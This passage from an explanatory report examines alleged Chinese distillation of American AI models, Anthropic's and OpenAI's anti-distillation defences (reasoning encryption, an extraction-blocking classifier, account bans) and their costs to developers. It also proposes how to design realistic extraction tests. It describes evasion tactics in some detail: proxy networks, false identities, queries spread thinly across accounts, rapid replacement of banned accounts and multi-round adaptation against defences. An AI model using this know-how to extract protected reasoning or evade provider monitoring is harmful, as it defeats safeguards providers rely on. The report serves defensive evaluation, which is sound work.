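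Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material.

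The coverage includes little of the companies' side. Alibaba and the university did not respond to Reuters. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but his article contains no reply.

Distillation itself is legal. It often breaks a provider's terms of use, but LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that breaching them is not the same as theft. LawAI thinks a trade-secret claim over the campaigns, as the labs describe them, would be very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It considers the use of false identities and other ways around access limits a more serious legal question. A tester's evidence about accounts may therefore matter more in court than evidence about models.

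The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The advisory calls it the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

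The published figures are not enough to determine how much the Chinese models gained from the American models' answers. The agencies base their conclusion partly on the scale of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a model learned from them. A better measure would be to train the same model without the American answers and compare the two, but only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models. Until someone does, it is safer to call copying "one factor among several", because that doesn't require knowing how large the factor is.

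### Defences in use and what they cost

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure behind this figure as the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so the capability of the copiers' surrogates may have fallen by much less.

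*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment on copying Claude Opus 4.8. A surrogate trained on the model's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by almost nine percentage points, a substantial drop, but 71.8% may still be good enough for many purposes. Without the surrogate's score before training, neither figure shows how much came from Claude.

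There are two other reasons to be careful with the 90 to 99% figure. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured reduction would overstate the real one if some copiers moved to a route that Anthropic can't see. The range is also wide, because a 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut. If the same percentages applied to the exchanges in the Alibaba-linked campaign, between 288,000 and 2.88 million would remain, while the main laboratory tests of language models used at most 10,000.

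To defend against copying, Anthropic restricted access to stored reasoning, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive through tighter usage limits. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they started. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers pay for access, so a provider earns more in the short run if it does nothing about them.

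The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, which is very low for a detector of this kind. If the rate refers to individual requests, a company whose agents make 5,000 legitimate requests a day could still have up to five of them wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests its safeguards block if the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%, so customers also pay for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

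The restriction on stored reasoning affects more developers. Claude's API returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed, including the instructions, the tools or earlier messages. Distillers had misused such changes, but ordinary developers also make them, for instance to shorten a long conversation or give an agent a new tool halfway through a task. Developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude then works without it and may produce many more tokens, which cost money.

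Anthropic introduced the rule gradually. It applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits and says that leaving conversations unchanged can reduce costs, because the API can reuse more of its earlier work.

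OpenAI described similar measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attempts succeeded at the same rates, the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI saw in two days of July would have produced about 8,640 successes against the older model and 32 against the newer one. Even at the lower rate, a campaign that sent millions of such prompts would succeed thousands of times. The real rate could also be higher, because a copier can keep trying new approaches after an internal test has ended.

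O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. Reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. When reasoning is hidden, someone testing a hosted agent for backdoors also loses this evidence and has to rely more on records of the agent's tool calls.

### What a realistic extraction test would include

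Laboratory tests of defences usually assume a much simpler copier than these reports describe. Libon and colleagues found that nearly all tests of defences that alter answers assume someone who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Their own experiments match the original test of antidistillation sampling and use 5,231 school mathematics problems. Even on those, a copier who processed the answers in simple ways before training got a significantly better surrogate than the original test had suggested.

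Libon and colleagues recommend that every test state the query budget, how many different prompts the copier has, and exactly what the API accepts and returns. Tests should report the number of prompts separately because good prompts are hard to produce, while repeating one takes only another query. The API description should include a date. Anthropic has removed an input option from its newer models, and many providers have restricted or stopped returning token probabilities, so a test from a year ago may describe a service that no longer exists.

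**Many accounts.** A company can measure how much millions of answers would help a copier without using 25,000 accounts, because it owns the model. It can generate the answers directly, train surrogates on increasing numbers of them and see where the improvement levels off. To test whether its monitoring would notice the copying, the testers need to spread their queries thinly across a group of accounts on a private copy of the service and mix them into ordinary traffic, as the proxy networks did.

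A test with 250 accounts sending 26 queries a day for 45 days would use about 290,000 queries, a hundredth as many as the Alibaba-linked campaign. It would be encouraging if the monitoring staff found the accounts, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because methods that link accounts have fewer connections to use in a small group and might do better against a large one.

The number of answers a copier collected before losing access is a more useful measure of detection than the time it took to catch the account. If two accounts are both caught after two hours, one that sends 60 requests a minute has collected 7,200 answers, while one that sends 26 a day has collected two or three.

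The February campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. An average score on general benchmarks would reveal little about these skills, so the owner should have the surrogate scored on each one separately, as Anthropic did with software faults.

Copiers also want more than answers to imitate. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade responses against a marking scheme, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. An extraction test that trains a surrogate only on the original model's answers, as all the MEA-Bench methods do, doesn't measure either use.

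Just Security, a US publication on law and national security, reports that new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned within hours. The advisory describes software that switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A test that ends at the first ban therefore stops where a real campaign would continue. A more realistic test would have several rounds, in which the copying team sees what the defenders did and may change its approach, and the defenders then respond. The rounds should be short because MiniMax needed less than a day to change its target. A defence that takes a week to update would spend most of that week facing a campaign it wasn't designed for.

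The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that each common method for extracting reasoning also has harmless uses. A company may ask for step-by-step explanations thousands of times because its own customers want them. People who use a proxy service may live in a country where the provider doesn't sell access. Test traffic should include customers like these, because random samples of ordinary chat will make the false positive rate look lower than it is.

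The Shanghai researchers built their training set from about 5,000 selected answers. A monitoring system tuned to detect campaigns of 28.8 million exchanges would be unlikely to detect one that small, so the test should include a copier who sends only a few thousand well-chosen queries.
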